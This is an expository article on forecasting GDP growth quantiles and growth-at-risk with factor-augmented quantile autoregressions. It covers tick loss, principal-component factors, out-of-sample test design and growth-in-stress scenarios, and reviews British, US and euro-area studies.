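# Latent macroeconomic factors and out-of-sample forecasts of GDP growth quantiles

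## What is being forecast, and how factors enter

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the total output of an economy, and most macroeconomic forecasting centres on its growth rate. The usual forecast is a single estimate of mean growth, such as about 2% over the coming year. Economists also forecast the whole distribution of growth, often through its conditional quantiles. The 10% conditional quantile is the value below which growth will fall with 10% probability, given what the forecaster knows today. The 50% quantile is the median, and a handful of quantiles between 5% and 95% describe the distribution well enough for most purposes.

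The simplest forecasts of GDP growth quantiles use only past growth. But there are hundreds of other monthly and quarterly series, on employment, orders, house building, prices, interest rates and credit, and some may contain information about future growth that past growth lacks. Since one regression cannot include them all, economists compress them into a few latent factors, which are unobserved series, estimated from the whole panel, that account for much of its common movement. To test whether these factors improve quantile forecasts for dates not used to estimate the model, one must define carefully what is predicted, from which data, and how the forecasts are scored.

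### Why quantiles as well as the mean

Two forecasts of GDP growth can have the same mean of 2% and still call for different policies. If the 10% quantile is 1% for one and −2% for the other, only the second involves a serious chance of recession. Manzan explains in *Forecasting the distribution of economic variables in a data-rich environment* that a distribution forecast matters whenever the decision maker's losses are asymmetric. He recalls that in January 2008 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee cut its policy rate by three quarters of a percentage point, citing increasing downside risks to growth. The committee that dates US recessions had not yet declared one.

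Growth quantiles are mainly used today to measure growth-at-risk, a low conditional quantile of future GDP growth, usually the 5% or 10% quantile. The IMF uses this measure in its *Global Financial Stability Report*, and in October 2025 it judged on this basis that risks to global financial stability remained elevated. According to Ahram Online's *IMF warns of elevated financial stability risks amid asset overvaluation, rising debt*, the IMF saw a 5% chance that global growth would fall below 0.5% one year ahead, so the 5% growth-at-risk was 0.5%.

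Quantile forecasts add information to a forecast of the mean only if the width or shape of the distribution changes. If news only moved the distribution up or down, every quantile would shift by the same amount and would equal the mean plus a fixed margin. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, found that when US financial conditions deteriorate, the mean of future growth falls and its volatility rises. The low quantiles therefore fall sharply while the high ones hardly move. A common measure of financial conditions is the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI), itself a factor estimated from many financial series. A short account of the same research, Liberty Street Economics' *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), compares the fitted lines for several quantiles and finds that the link between tight conditions and low growth is steepest for the bottom 5%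 of outcomes.

### Tick loss and quantile regression

A forecaster never gets to see the quantile. As Phella (2020), in *Forecasting With Factor-Augmented Quantile Autoregressions*, points out, the data eventually reveal what growth was, and never what its 10% quantile had been. The score therefore has to compare a quantile forecast with an ordinary outcome, and the standard choice is the tick loss, also called the quantile score. Write $\tau$ for the quantile level, $q$ for the forecast, $y$ for the outcome and $u = y - q$ for the miss. Then

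$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\bigl(\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 if the outcome lies below the forecast and 0 otherwise. Take a 10% quantile forecast of 0%. If growth turns out to be −1%, then $u=-1$ and the loss is $-1 \times (0.1-1) = 0.9$. If growth turns out to be +2%, the loss is $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. The miss on the upside is twice as large and costs less than a quarter as much, which is as it should be, since outcomes ought to lie above a 10% quantile nine times in ten.

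With these weights, the $\tau$ quantile minimises the average tick loss, just as the mean minimises the average squared error. Raising the forecast $q$ slightly increases the loss from each outcome below $q$ at a rate of $1-\tau$ and reduces the loss from each outcome above it at a rate of $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and ten outcomes, the two effects cancel when one outcome lies below $q$ and nine lie above, because $1 \times 0.9 = 9 \times 0.1$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median.

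Quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, uses the same loss for estimation. Where ordinary regression picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors, quantile regression picks those that minimise the sum of tick losses:

$$\hat\theta(\tau) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \rho_\tau\bigl(y_{t+h} - x_t'\theta\bigr).$$

Here $x_t$ holds the predictors known at date $t$, and $h$ is the forecast horizon in periods. The forecaster runs a separate regression for each quantile level $\tau$, so a predictor can have a large coefficient at the 10% quantile and a coefficient of zero at the median.

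Average tick loss depends on how volatile growth is, so researchers report relative loss, which is a model's average tick loss divided by that of its benchmark. If a model with factors averages 0.38 and a model with only past growth averages 0.40, the relative loss is 0.95, a 5% improvement.

### Quantile autoregression, the benchmark

The natural benchmark is a quantile regression of growth on its own past values, the quantile autoregression (QAR). For a forecast $h$ periods ahead with $p$ lags, the form that Manzan uses, it reads

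$$Q_{t+h|t}(\tau) = \alpha(\tau) + \beta_1(\tau)\,y_t + \beta_2(\tau)\,y_{t-1} + \dots + \beta_p(\tau)\,y_{t-p+1}.$$

A QAR(1) uses one lag and a QAR(2) uses two. The number of lags may differ between quantiles. Manzan chooses it by minimising $T\log\hat\sigma_\tau(p) + \tfrac{p}{2}\log T$, where $T$ is the number of observations and $\hat\sigma_\tau(p)$ is the average tick loss of the fitted model with $p$ lags. An extra lag lowers this criterion only if it reduces the first term by more than the $\tfrac{1}{2}\log T$ it adds to the second.

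Koenker and Xiao (2006), in *Quantile autoregression*, supplied the theory for the case in which the slopes vary with $\tau$. Their model treats each period as a random draw $U_t$ between 0 and 1, with low draws for bad periods and high draws for good ones, and lets that single draw set every coefficient:

$$y_t = \theta_0(U_t) + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\theta_j(U_t)\,y_{t-j}.$$

One of their simulated series has an autoregressive slope of $0.85 + 0.25\,U_t$. In a bad period with $U_t = 0.1$, the slope is 0.875 and the series drifts back towards its mean. In a good period with $U_t = 0.9$, the slope is 1.075 and the series temporarily moves away from its mean explosively. The series is still stationary because the average squared slope is below one. An ordinary autoregression has a constant slope, so it cannot produce this asymmetry.

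Suppose a QAR gives a 10% quantile of $-2 + 0.6y$ and a median of $1 + 0.3y$, where $y$ is the latest growth rate in per cent. After growth of 2%, the forecasts are −0.8% and 1.6%, a gap of 2.4 points. After growth of −4%, they are −4.4% and −0.2%, a gap of 4.2 points. Because its slopes vary across quantiles, a QAR can widen the lower tail after weak growth without using other series. This makes it a more demanding benchmark for factors than an autoregression with constant variance.

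The same two lines cross at $y = 10$. After growth of 12%, the forecast 10% quantile is 5.2% and the median is 4.6%, even though the 10% quantile cannot exceed the median. Economists call this quantile crossing. It arises because each quantile is estimated by a separate regression, and any two straight lines that are not parallel cross somewhere. Koenker and Xiao note that the estimated quantiles are always in the right order at the average value of the predictors, and they advise treating the straight lines as local approximations. Crossing therefore occurs far from the average, in the unusual quarters for which a forecaster most wants the tails. The usual fix, which Manzan adopts from Chernozhukov and colleagues (2010), is to sort the forecasts for each date from smallest to largest, so that in the example 4.6% becomes the 10% quantile and 5.2% the median. Sorting removes the crossing,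 but it cannot make a straight line fit better where the data are thin.

### From a hundred series to a few factors

Adding other macroeconomic series to the QAR one by one soon becomes impossible. Phella's British panel has 174 series and 109 quarters, so a regression on all of them would have more coefficients than observations. The way out is to assume that the series move together for a small number of reasons:

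$$X_t = \Lambda F_t + e_t.$$

The vector $X_t$ contains the $N$ series at date $t$, $F_t$ contains the $r$ latent factors, and the $N \times r$ matrix $\Lambda$ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each series responds to each factor. The remainder $e_t$ is specific to the individual series. For example, a recession would show up in $F_t$ and a strike in one industry would show up in $e_t$.

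The standard estimation method is principal components, as Stock and Watson (2002), in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, set it out. The forecaster transforms each series until it is stationary, which for most series means taking growth rates, and then standardises it to mean zero and variance one, so that the units of measurement have no influence. The loadings and factors are the values that minimise the average squared remainder,

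$$V(F,\Lambda) = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(x_{it} - \Lambda_i F_t\bigr)^2 .$$

This problem has an exact solution even though both $\Lambda$ and $F$ are unknown. Let $X$ be the data matrix, with a row for each date and a column for each series. The estimated loadings $\hat\Lambda$ are the eigenvectors of $X'X$ for its $r$ largest eigenvalues, scaled so that $\hat\Lambda'\hat\Lambda/N$ is the identity matrix. The estimated factors are $\hat F_t = \hat\Lambda' X_t / N$, so each factor is a weighted average of that date's series. The first factor explains the most variance in the panel, and each later one explains the most of what remains.

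The method works because averaging many series cancels much of their individual noise. Suppose every series equals one common factor plus its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 such series equals the factor plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Real series have correlated noise, which Stock and Watson allow for as long as the correlation is weak. They prove that, as both the number of series and the number of dates grow, forecasts of the mean from estimated factors converge to the forecasts one would make knowing the true factors. This still holds if the loadings drift slightly, unless many series drift together. In their simulations, where a score of 1 means a perfect match with the true-factor forecast, the score was 0.93 with 100 dates, 100 series and five factors, but fell to around 0.6 with only 25 dates.

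For any invertible matrix $R$, the products $\Lambda F_t$ and $(\Lambda R)(R^{-1}F_t)$ are the same, so we cannot tell from the data whether a set of factors or a rotated or sign-flipped version of it is the right one. Forecasts are unaffected because the regression coefficients adjust, but a label such as "the real activity factor" is the researcher's interpretation. The estimated factors are ordered by how much of the panel's variance they explain, and Phella notes that this order need not match their power to forecast a particular series.

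The forecaster must also choose the number of factors. The usual criteria, from Bai and Ng, minimise $\ln V_k + k\,g(N,T)$, where $V_k$ is the smallest average squared remainder attainable with $k$ factors and $g$ is the penalty for each additional factor. A common version is $g = \frac{N+T}{NT}\ln\min(N,T)$. With 100 series and 100 dates, this penalty is 0.092, so another factor must reduce the remaining variance by about 9% to be included. That is a demanding threshold when there are many small factors. In Stock and Watson's simulation with ten true factors and a panel of this size, the criterion with this penalty scored 0.16 on the scale above, while one with half the penalty scored 0.83. Some researchers avoid the problem by fixing the number of factors in advance.

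### The factor-augmented quantile autoregression

Putting the estimated factors into the QAR gives the factor-augmented quantile autoregression (FA-QAR):

$$Q_{t+h|t}(\tau) = \alpha(\tau) + \beta_1(\tau)\,y_t + \dots + \beta_p(\tau)\,y_{t-p+1} + \gamma_1(\tau)\,\hat F_{1,t} + \dots + \gamma_K(\tau)\,\hat F_{K,t}.$$

The FA-QAR uses the same factor series at every quantile, and only their coefficients $\gamma_k(\tau)$ change. Some newer papers, including *Quantile Factor Models* (2019), also estimate factors for particular quantiles. If all the $\gamma_k(\tau)$ are zero, the FA-QAR reduces to the QAR, so comparing the two with the same lags isolates what the factors add.

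The model joins two strands of research, one of which began with forecasts of the mean. In their 2002 article, Stock and Watson used 149 monthly series to forecast US industrial production twelve months ahead, for every month from 1970 to 1997. The mean squared error of the factor forecast was 0.58 times that of an autoregression. The ratio was 0.94 with one factor and 0.62 with two, so most of the gain came from the second factor. Adding lags of production to the factors raised the ratio to 0.69. These results did much to make factor forecasts popular, but they concern the mean of a monthly output index and do not directly measure how well factors forecast the tails of GDP growth.

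The other strand is the quantile autoregression of Koenker and Xiao. *Quantile regression models with factor‐augmented predictors and information criterion* (Ando and Tsay, 2011) combines the two strands. Ando and Tsay estimate factors by principal components, enter them in a standard quantile regression, and choose among candidate models with a criterion that accounts for the factors being estimated. In *FARS*, a software package for such models, Bellocca, Garrón and colleagues (2025) credit Adrian and colleagues with popularizing the approach through growth-at-risk.

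### What a fair forecasting test requires

An in-sample test checks whether the factors help describe the data used to estimate the model. An out-of-sample test evaluates the model's forecasts for dates whose outcomes it has not used. This kind of test is easy to get wrong because information from the future can enter at several points.

1. Split the sample. Keep an initial stretch for estimation and set aside the rest for forecasting.
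2. Stand at the end of the initial stretch, date $T$. Using only data up to $T$, standardise the series, estimate the factors, and choose the numbers of factors and lags.
3. Estimate the QAR and the FA-QAR. The latest usable pair matches predictors from date $T-h$ with growth at date $T$, since later outcomes have not happened yet.
4. Insert the values for date $T$ and forecast the quantiles of growth at $T+h$.
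5. Score both forecasts against the outcome with the tick loss.
6. Move one period on, re-estimate everything, and repeat to the end of the sample.
7. Average the losses, compute the relative loss, and test whether the difference could be chance.

Step 2 is the easiest to neglect. A researcher who estimates the factors once on the full sample and then forecasts 2007 has used data from the 2008 recession to set the weights. Even standardising with full-sample means and variances uses a little information from after the forecast date. In the companion article *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, also from 2002, Stock and Watson repeated every stage each month, including the screening for outliers. Their industrial production exercise illustrates step 3. For the twelve-month forecast made in January 1970, they estimated the factors with data through that month, but the regression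 used predictors only through January 1969, because the latest production figure available to match with them was for January 1970.

Forecasters can re-estimate a model on all past data (a recursive window) or on a fixed number of recent periods (a rolling window). The recursive window gives more precise estimates if the economy behaves as it did decades ago. The rolling window adapts if it does not, but its estimates are noisier, especially in the tails, where few observations are informative. Manzan uses both, with a rolling window of about 180 months. The choice also affects which series enter the factors. Only 118 of his 143 series go back to the start of the sample in 1960, so the recursive factors use those 118, whereas the rolling factors add newer series as they become available.

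For step 7, let $d_t$ be the tick loss of the QAR minus that of the FA-QAR at date $t$. The test statistic is the average of $d_t$ divided by its standard error, and it is approximately standard normal in large samples if the two models are equally accurate. Forecasts several periods ahead overlap, so one bad quarter can worsen several consecutive forecasts, and the standard error has to allow for the correlation between neighbouring dates. Manzan uses this approach, due to Giacomini and White, and notes, as many users do not, that its theory assumes estimation error does not vanish as the sample grows. That assumption fits a rolling window but not a recursive one, so his recursive results are approximate.

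### Coverage

A forecast can have a lower loss than the benchmark's and still be poorly calibrated, since both models may be poor. Coverage compares the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval with the share intended. The interval between the 10% and 90% quantile forecasts should contain 80% of outcomes, and about 10% of outcomes should fall below the 10% quantile forecast. Phella checks the coverage of each quantile by building a narrow band around it. For the median, the band runs from the 45% to the 55% quantile and should contain 10% of outcomes.

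Coverage is a weak test in short samples. If 50 independent forecasts of the 10% quantile are correct, growth should fall below them five times on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so anything from one to nine times (2% to 18%) would not be unusual. Coverage also ignores how far growth falls below the forecast. A 10% quantile forecast that never changes will have perfect coverage if growth happens to fall below it one time in ten, even though it gives no warning of when low growth is more likely.

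To fill the first of these gaps, Phella adds the interval score of Gneiting and Raftery. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ with intended coverage $p$, the score is the width $U-L$ plus $2/(1-p)$ times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. An 80% interval from −1% to 3% scores 4 if growth falls inside it and $4 + 10 \times 1 = 14$ if growth is −2%. Lower is better, so the score favours narrow intervals and penalises large misses.

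### The data a forecaster would have had

A forecasting test can use only data for periods before each forecast and still include numbers that were not published until later, because statistical agencies revise GDP and many other series, sometimes years afterward. Real-time data are the figures as published at the forecast date, before those revisions. Stock and Watson simulated real-time forecasting in the sense that they never used a later month to forecast an earlier one, but they took their series from a database as it stood in May 1999, and they say that true real-time data would give different results.

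Publication delays also limit the data available to a forecaster. In his forecasts for the Federal Reserve's meetings at the end of January 2007, 2008 and 2009, Manzan uses data only through December because the January figures are not published until mid-February. A factor built from a hundred series is subject to the delays and revisions of all of them, while a quantile autoregression (QAR) is subject only to those of growth. Averaging may cancel out some of the revisions if they are unrelated across series, so one cannot tell in advance which model will lose more accuracy when tested on first-published instead of revised data.

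## Do factors explain the growth distribution in sample?

Factors are unlikely to improve forecasts out of sample if they explain nothing beyond what past growth explains in sample, so researchers usually begin there. They can formally test whether a quantile autoregression (QAR) omits relevant information, or fit a factor-augmented one (FA-QAR) and see which quantiles the factors affect. Studies of both kinds have found that factors help explain GDP growth, but they disagree about which part of the distribution the factors affect.

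### A test for what the QAR leaves out

The formal test comes from Phella (2020), *Consistent Specification Test of the Quantile Autoregression*. It relies on the fact that when a quantile model such as a QAR gives the correct 10% quantile, growth falls below it in 10% of quarters, and nothing known beforehand helps predict which ones. Suppose instead that growth fell below the QAR's 10% quantile in 20% of the quarters that followed a high value of some factor, and never after a low value. If each group contained half the quarters, overall coverage would still be 10%, but the factor would contain information that the QAR lacks.

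To detect such patterns, Phella gives each quarter a score of $1-\tau$ if growth fell below the fitted quantile and $-\tau$ if it did not. She then weights the scores by what was known one quarter earlier and adds them up:

$$S_T(\xi,\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\bigl(y_t \le \hat q_t(\tau)\bigr)-\tau\bigr]\exp\bigl(\xi'\Phi(\hat I_{t-1})\bigr).$$

Here $\hat q_t(\tau)$ is the fitted quantile, $\hat I_{t-1}$ holds past growth and the estimated factors, and $\Phi$ maps each of these variables into a bounded range (Phella uses the arctangent). The vector $\xi$ determines the weight on each quarter. In the example above, the average score is 0.1 after a high factor and −0.1 after a low one. Equal weights give an average of zero, but a weight of 2 after a high factor and 0.5 after a low one gives $(0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 0.5)/2 = 0.075$. Earlier work by Bierens implies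 that if past growth or the factors predict the scores in any way, some choice of $\xi$ will reveal it. The test statistic therefore averages the square of $S_T$ over a grid of values of $\xi$ and over quantile levels from 10% to 90%.

How large the statistic must be to count as evidence against the model depends on the process that generated the data, because Phella must estimate the QAR's coefficients before she can compute the scores. She therefore uses a bootstrap to find critical values for each application. She draws quarters at random with replacement, keeping each quarter's growth, lagged growth, factor and weights together. She then re-estimates the model and recomputes the statistic as a deviation from its value in the original data. She repeats this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of bootstrap statistics that exceed the original one. She can draw single quarters instead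 of longer blocks because, if the model is right, the scores are unpredictable from one quarter to the next.

A rejection of the QAR could mean that the model lacks a factor, has too few lags, or wrongly assumes a linear relationship. Phella therefore adds the estimated factors to the regression and applies the same test to the FA-QAR. If the FA-QAR passes, she concludes that the factors were the missing variable. If it also fails, she doubts the linear form.

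### British growth and inflation

Phella applied the test to 177 quarterly British series covering the 109 quarters from the second quarter of 1991 to the second quarter of 2018. The usual criteria selected one factor and one lag. For GDP growth, she rejected the QAR(1), with p-values of 0.006 with five quantile levels, 0.004 with nine and 0.002 with seventeen. She did not reject the FA-QAR, which had p-values between 0.33 and 0.44. For consumer price inflation, she did not reject the QAR(1), which has no factor and had p-values between 0.31 and 0.39.

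The rejection for growth is more trustworthy than the passes. Phella simulated data in which growth depended on a factor, with a coefficient of 0.8, that the QAR omitted. With 300 observations, the test detected the omission in 96.8% of 1,000 trials. With 100 observations, it did so in only 7.4%, little more than the 3.4% of trials in which it rejected a correct QAR. In small samples, then, the test rarely rejects a correct model but usually fails to reject a faulty one. With only 109 quarters of data, the FA-QAR could pass despite omitting something important, and so could the QAR for inflation.

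Two other points weaken the conclusion that the growth model was missing the factor. Phella describes the growth rates as annual. If they are changes over four quarters, neighbouring observations share three of those quarters, and one lag may be too few. The factor may then be making up for missing lags. The test also treats the estimated factor as the true one. Phella proves that this does no harm in large panels, but her bound on the error shrinks with $\sqrt{T/N}$, which is 0.78 for 109 quarters and 177 series. The bound may well overstate the error, but the proof gives little reassurance for a panel of this shape.

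In the fitted FA-QAR, the factor's coefficient is not significantly different from zero at low quantiles, where only past growth has explanatory power. The coefficient grows in size through the middle of the distribution and is largest at the upper quantiles, where the effect of past growth weakens slightly. In the United States, by contrast, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone found that financial conditions move mainly the low quantiles.

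Phella's fitted quantiles nevertheless move more in the lower tail of British growth than in the upper tail. Around the 2008 crisis, the 10% quantile lay much further below the median than the 90% quantile lay above it. Since the factor has little weight at low quantiles, most of this movement must come from past growth, which a QAR already includes. The missing factor that the test detected is therefore of little use for measuring growth-at-risk in Britain. These results are all in sample. Phella scored forecasts in a separate study, which the previous section drew on.

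### Factors at several levels

Phella's single factor summarises one country's data. A country's growth also depends on the rest of the world, and a panel that mixes domestic and foreign series has a structure that ordinary principal components ignore. Some common movements affect every series, while others affect only, say, foreign stock markets and exchange rates. González-Rivera, Rodríguez-Caballero and Ruiz (2023), in *Expecting the unexpected*, a study of US growth that the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* published in 2024, use a multilevel factor model for this reason. For series $i$ in block $k$ of the panel, a simple version reads

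$$x_{it} = \mu_i G_t + \kappa_i S_t + \lambda_i B_{k,t} + e_{it}.$$

The global factor $G_t$ enters every series. The factor $S_t$ enters the series in several blocks, and $\kappa_i$ is zero for series in the others. The factor $B_{k,t}$ enters only the series in block $k$. The panel in the US application runs quarterly from the third quarter of 2005 to the first quarter of 2020 and has 519 series: GDP growth in 63 countries, 248 domestic macroeconomic series and 208 international financial series. González-Rivera and colleagues extract five factors: a global factor, a worldwide factor that the foreign macroeconomic and financial series share, and one factor each for world finance, the domestic economy and the world economy.

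Because some loadings are fixed at zero, the factors can't be estimated in one step, as they can with principal components. The estimation starts from rough values of the factors and alternates between two sets of least-squares regressions. The first regresses the series on the current factors to update the loadings, keeping the zeros fixed. The second regresses the series at each date on the loadings to update the factors. The estimation stops when the sum of squared residuals no longer falls. With *FARS*, their software for these models, Bellocca and colleagues re-estimated the US factors in 47 rounds. Their output implies that the five factors account for about half of the panel's variance.

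González-Rivera and colleagues chose the number of factors in each block by eye, from a plot of the variance each additional factor explains, because the formal criteria gave conflicting results. A forecaster who repeated the exercise every quarter would have to make this judgement each time.

### Growth in stress

The researchers then run quantile regressions of next quarter's growth on the five factors and current growth. These give only a handful of quantiles, so at each date the researchers fit them with a skewed $t$ distribution, whose four parameters set its centre, spread, asymmetry and tail thickness. Growth-at-risk is the 5% quantile of the fitted distribution, given the estimated factors for that date.

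Growth in stress replaces those estimates with a deliberately bad set of values. Write $\hat F_t$ for the estimated factors, $M_t$ for the covariance matrix of their estimation errors and $r$ for their number. The researchers consider all factor values on the boundary of the region that should contain the true factors with probability $\alpha$, usually 95%, and pick the point that makes the 5% quantile of growth as low as possible:

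$$\min_F\ \hat q_{0.05}(y_{t+1}\mid y_t,F)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (F-\hat F_t)'M_t^{-1}(F-\hat F_t)=\chi^2_{r,\alpha}.$$

Since the quantile is linear in the factors, the minimum before any smoothing equals the ordinary 5% quantile minus $\sqrt{\chi^2_{r,\alpha}}\,\sqrt{\beta'M_t\beta}$, where $\beta$ holds the factors' coefficients at the 5% quantile. With five factors and $\alpha = 95\%$, the first square root is 3.33. If only one factor matters, its coefficient is 1, and the factor's standard error is 0.3, the quantile falls by $3.33 \times 0.3$, or about one percentage point.

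Another weakness of the measure is that the scenario's severity depends partly on the number of series. In the formula, the matrix $M_t$ describes how precisely the factors are estimated, and its main component shrinks as the panel grows. A country with poorly measured factors will therefore look more vulnerable than one with the same economy and better data.

With data through the first quarter of 2020, growth-at-risk for the second quarter was −15.29% at an annual rate and growth in stress was −29.13%. Actual growth was −31.20%, much closer to growth in stress, but any sufficiently severe scenario would have come close. The researchers also computed scenarios at stress levels of 70% and 99%, and nobody could have known in advance which to believe. For the first quarter of 2021, four quarters ahead, the same model put growth-at-risk at +2.55%, which left only a 5% chance of anything worse.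 The researchers read this as pointing to a possible recovery, but it was a very confident prediction to make at the start of a pandemic.

In the stressed scenario for early 2020, the world macroeconomic factor was −7.52 and the worldwide factor was −5.74, while the other three lay between −1.26 and 1.94. González-Rivera and colleagues conclude that the threat to US growth came from abroad, and that neither domestic nor financial information was so influential by itself. However, these values are the levels of the factors in the scenario, not their effects on growth. A factor can take an extreme value there because the 5% quantile depends on it, because the data measure it poorly, or because it was already extreme when the quarter began.

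González-Rivera and colleagues say that building such scenarios is not strictly forecasting. Growth should fall below the growth-in-stress line less than 5% of the time, but the method does not specify the exact frequency. Without it, a researcher cannot check the line's coverage or choose the tick loss to score it. Growth-at-risk has a stated frequency, but one quarter's outcome cannot establish whether the factors improve growth-at-risk forecasts.

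The sample is also very short for estimating tails. Its 59 quarters include one complete recession and the opening quarter of the pandemic, and they provide 58 pairs of predictors and outcomes for a regression with seven coefficients. A fitted quantile line with seven coefficients normally passes exactly through seven observations, and at most 5% of the observations, here two quarters, can lie below a 5% line. The estimated effect of each factor on the tail therefore depends on a few quarters, mostly from the same crisis.

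Bellocca and colleagues also rerun the US example further into the tail, with a 1% quantile. One per cent of 58 observations is less than one, so no quarter can lie below the fitted line. The line simply passes through the worst quarters and lies below the rest. The package can produce forecasts from new data, but the growth-at-risk and growth-in-stress series in this example are in sample.

### Four euro-area economies

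Lissona and Ruiz (2025), in *Heterogeneous economic growth vulnerability across Euro Area countries under stressed scenarios*, apply the same approach to Germany, France, Italy and Spain, with a longer sample from the second quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2024. They extract one macroeconomic and one financial factor common to all four countries, and add two macroeconomic factors and one financial factor for each country. Each country's regression includes five of the fourteen factors. The dependent variable is quarter-on-quarter growth.

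The common financial factor rises when stock prices fall and long-term interest rates go up, so one would expect it to lower growth. Lissona and Ruiz find that it does, most strongly in the lower tail. The table gives some of their estimates at the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

| Country | Coefficient on past growth (5% / 50% / 95%) | Coefficient on common financial factor (5% / 50% / 95%) | In-sample fit (5% / 50% / 95%) |
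|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.36 / −0.12 / −0.26 | −1.01 / −0.13 / −0.24 | 0.20 / 0.06 / 0.28 |
| France | 0.34 / −0.04 / 0.06 | −0.35 / −0.19 / −0.14 | 0.24 / 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Italy | 0.58 / 0.40 / −0.06 | −0.40 / −0.11 / −0.25 | 0.29 / 0.14 / 0.22 |
| Spain | 0.39 / 0.34 / 0.16 | −0.11 / −0.10 / 0.18 | 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.22 |

In Germany, a one-unit rise in the common financial factor lowers the 5% quantile of quarterly growth by about one percentage point and the median by only 0.13. In Spain, the financial factor hardly matters at any quantile, and the 5% quantile responds mainly to past growth, the common macroeconomic factor and a Spanish factor built largely from confidence surveys and labour productivity. In the other three countries, the common macroeconomic factor is not significant at the 5% quantile once the regression includes the local factors. These estimates agree with the American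 evidence on financial conditions but conflict with Phella's British result, where the factor mattered least at the bottom of the distribution. Part of the difference may arise because Phella extracts a single factor from macroeconomic and financial series together.

Lissona and Ruiz measure fit by the share of a constant forecast's tick loss that the model removes, so zero means no improvement and one means a perfect fit. The fit is better at the 5% quantile than at the median in all four countries. Some of that difference would arise by chance, so it is weaker support for using factors to measure downside risk than it seems. There are 97 usable quarters and six predictors, including past growth. If growth were normally distributed and all six predictors were useless, a standard large-sample approximation implies that the fit would still be about 0.05 at the median and about 0.14 at the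 5% quantile, where there are fewer observations to estimate from. Germany's fit of 0.06 at the median is close to what noise would produce. At the 5% quantile, Germany's 0.20 is only somewhat better than noise, while Spain's 0.40 is well above it.

The p-values need caution too. Lissona and Ruiz compute them on the assumption that the size of the regression errors does not depend on the predictors. Under that assumption, a predictor has the same slope at every quantile, which their estimates contradict. They also replace extreme observations, mostly from the pandemic, with a local median. This matters in a study of the worst quarters, because it flattens the worst one, the pandemic slump, in the GDP series they plot.

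Under stress, the 5% quantile of quarterly growth falls by an average of about 3 percentage points in Germany and 1.1 in Italy. When Lissona and Ruiz stress only the macroeconomic factors, growth in stress barely changes in Spain but rises to roughly growth-at-risk in Italy. They conclude that financial conditions amplify downturns in every country except Spain.

The scenarios also show how measurement error affects the method. In Spain and France, the second local macroeconomic factor moves furthest, by 3.8 and 3.6 units on average. Its coefficients at the 5% quantile are only −0.10 and 0.08, but Lissona and Ruiz note that the factor is very imprecisely estimated in those two countries. The minimisation can therefore move it far.

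We cannot tell from the coefficients or the measure of fit how much the factors explain beyond past growth. Past growth has a sizeable positive coefficient at the 5% quantile in all four countries, and Lissona and Ruiz do not compare their model with a QAR. They call the fitted quantiles one-step-ahead forecasts but estimate the coefficients on the full sample. They also estimate the factors with a smoothing method that uses observations from after each date.

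## Why a better in-sample fit may not forecast better

Adding a factor to a quantile autoregression (QAR) can never raise its in-sample tick loss, because the regression could always set the factor's coefficient to zero. It can raise the out-of-sample loss, because the forecaster has to use an estimated coefficient, and the error in that estimate makes the forecasts worse on average. A factor improves forecasts only if its information lowers the loss by more than the estimation error raises it.

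### The cost of estimating a coefficient

Suppose the true $\tau$ quantile of growth is a linear function of $k$ predictors, counting the intercept. Let $f$ be the density of the errors at that quantile, which measures how thickly outcomes cluster around it. If a forecast lies $\delta$ above the true quantile, the chance of an outcome below the forecast is about $\tau + f\delta$ instead of $\tau$. With the tick loss's weights of $1-\tau$ below the forecast and $\tau$ above it, raising the forecast a little more increases the expected loss at the rate

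$$(\tau+f\delta)(1-\tau)-(1-\tau-f\delta)\,\tau = f\delta .$$

Adding this up from zero to $\delta$ gives an extra loss of $f\delta^2/2$. This loss grows with the square of the miss, so small misses add very little.

The typical size of $\delta$ follows from the standard large-sample theory of quantile regression, in which the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients is $\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{Tf^2}\,\Omega^{-1}$, with $\Omega$ the average of $x_t x_t'$. A forecast for a typical date then misses the true quantile by an amount whose expected square is $\tau(1-\tau)k/(Tf^2)$. Multiplying by $f/2$ gives the expected extra loss out of sample:

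$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)\,k}{2Tf}.$$

In sample, the same error makes the loss lower than it would be at the true coefficients, because the estimated coefficients minimise the loss in that sample. The curvature is the same, so the expected difference is again $\tau(1-\tau)k/(2Tf)$. The out-of-sample loss is too high by the same amount, which makes the expected gap between the two losses $\tau(1-\tau)k/(Tf)$. Giessing and He (2018), in *On the Predictive Risk in Misspecified Quantile Regression*, prove this result for the total gap.

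With normal errors, each extra coefficient raises the expected forecast loss by a fraction $\tau(1-\tau)/(2T\phi^2)$ of the loss from forecasting the true quantile, where $T$ is the number of observations and $\phi$ is the standard normal density at that quantile. The table gives the values for 100 observations, or 25 years of quarterly data.

| Quantile | Cost of one coefficient | Cost of five factors | Break-even effect of a factor |
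|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 11% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 7% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 4% | 0.13 |

The last column shows how strong a factor must be for including it to improve the forecast. Leaving out a factor with variance one and coefficient $\gamma$ raises the expected loss by about $f\gamma^2/2$, and estimating its coefficient raises it by $\tau(1-\tau)/(2Tf)$. The two are equal when $\gamma$ is as large as its standard error. If the errors in growth have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a one-standard-deviation move in the factor must shift the 5% quantile by at least 0.42 points, but the median by only 0.25. Forecasts of growth-at-risk are therefore the hardest to improve by adding predictors.

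Five useless factors would give a relative loss of about 1.11 at the 5% quantile. A relative loss of 1.00 therefore means that the five factors contain just enough information to offset the error added by estimating their coefficients.

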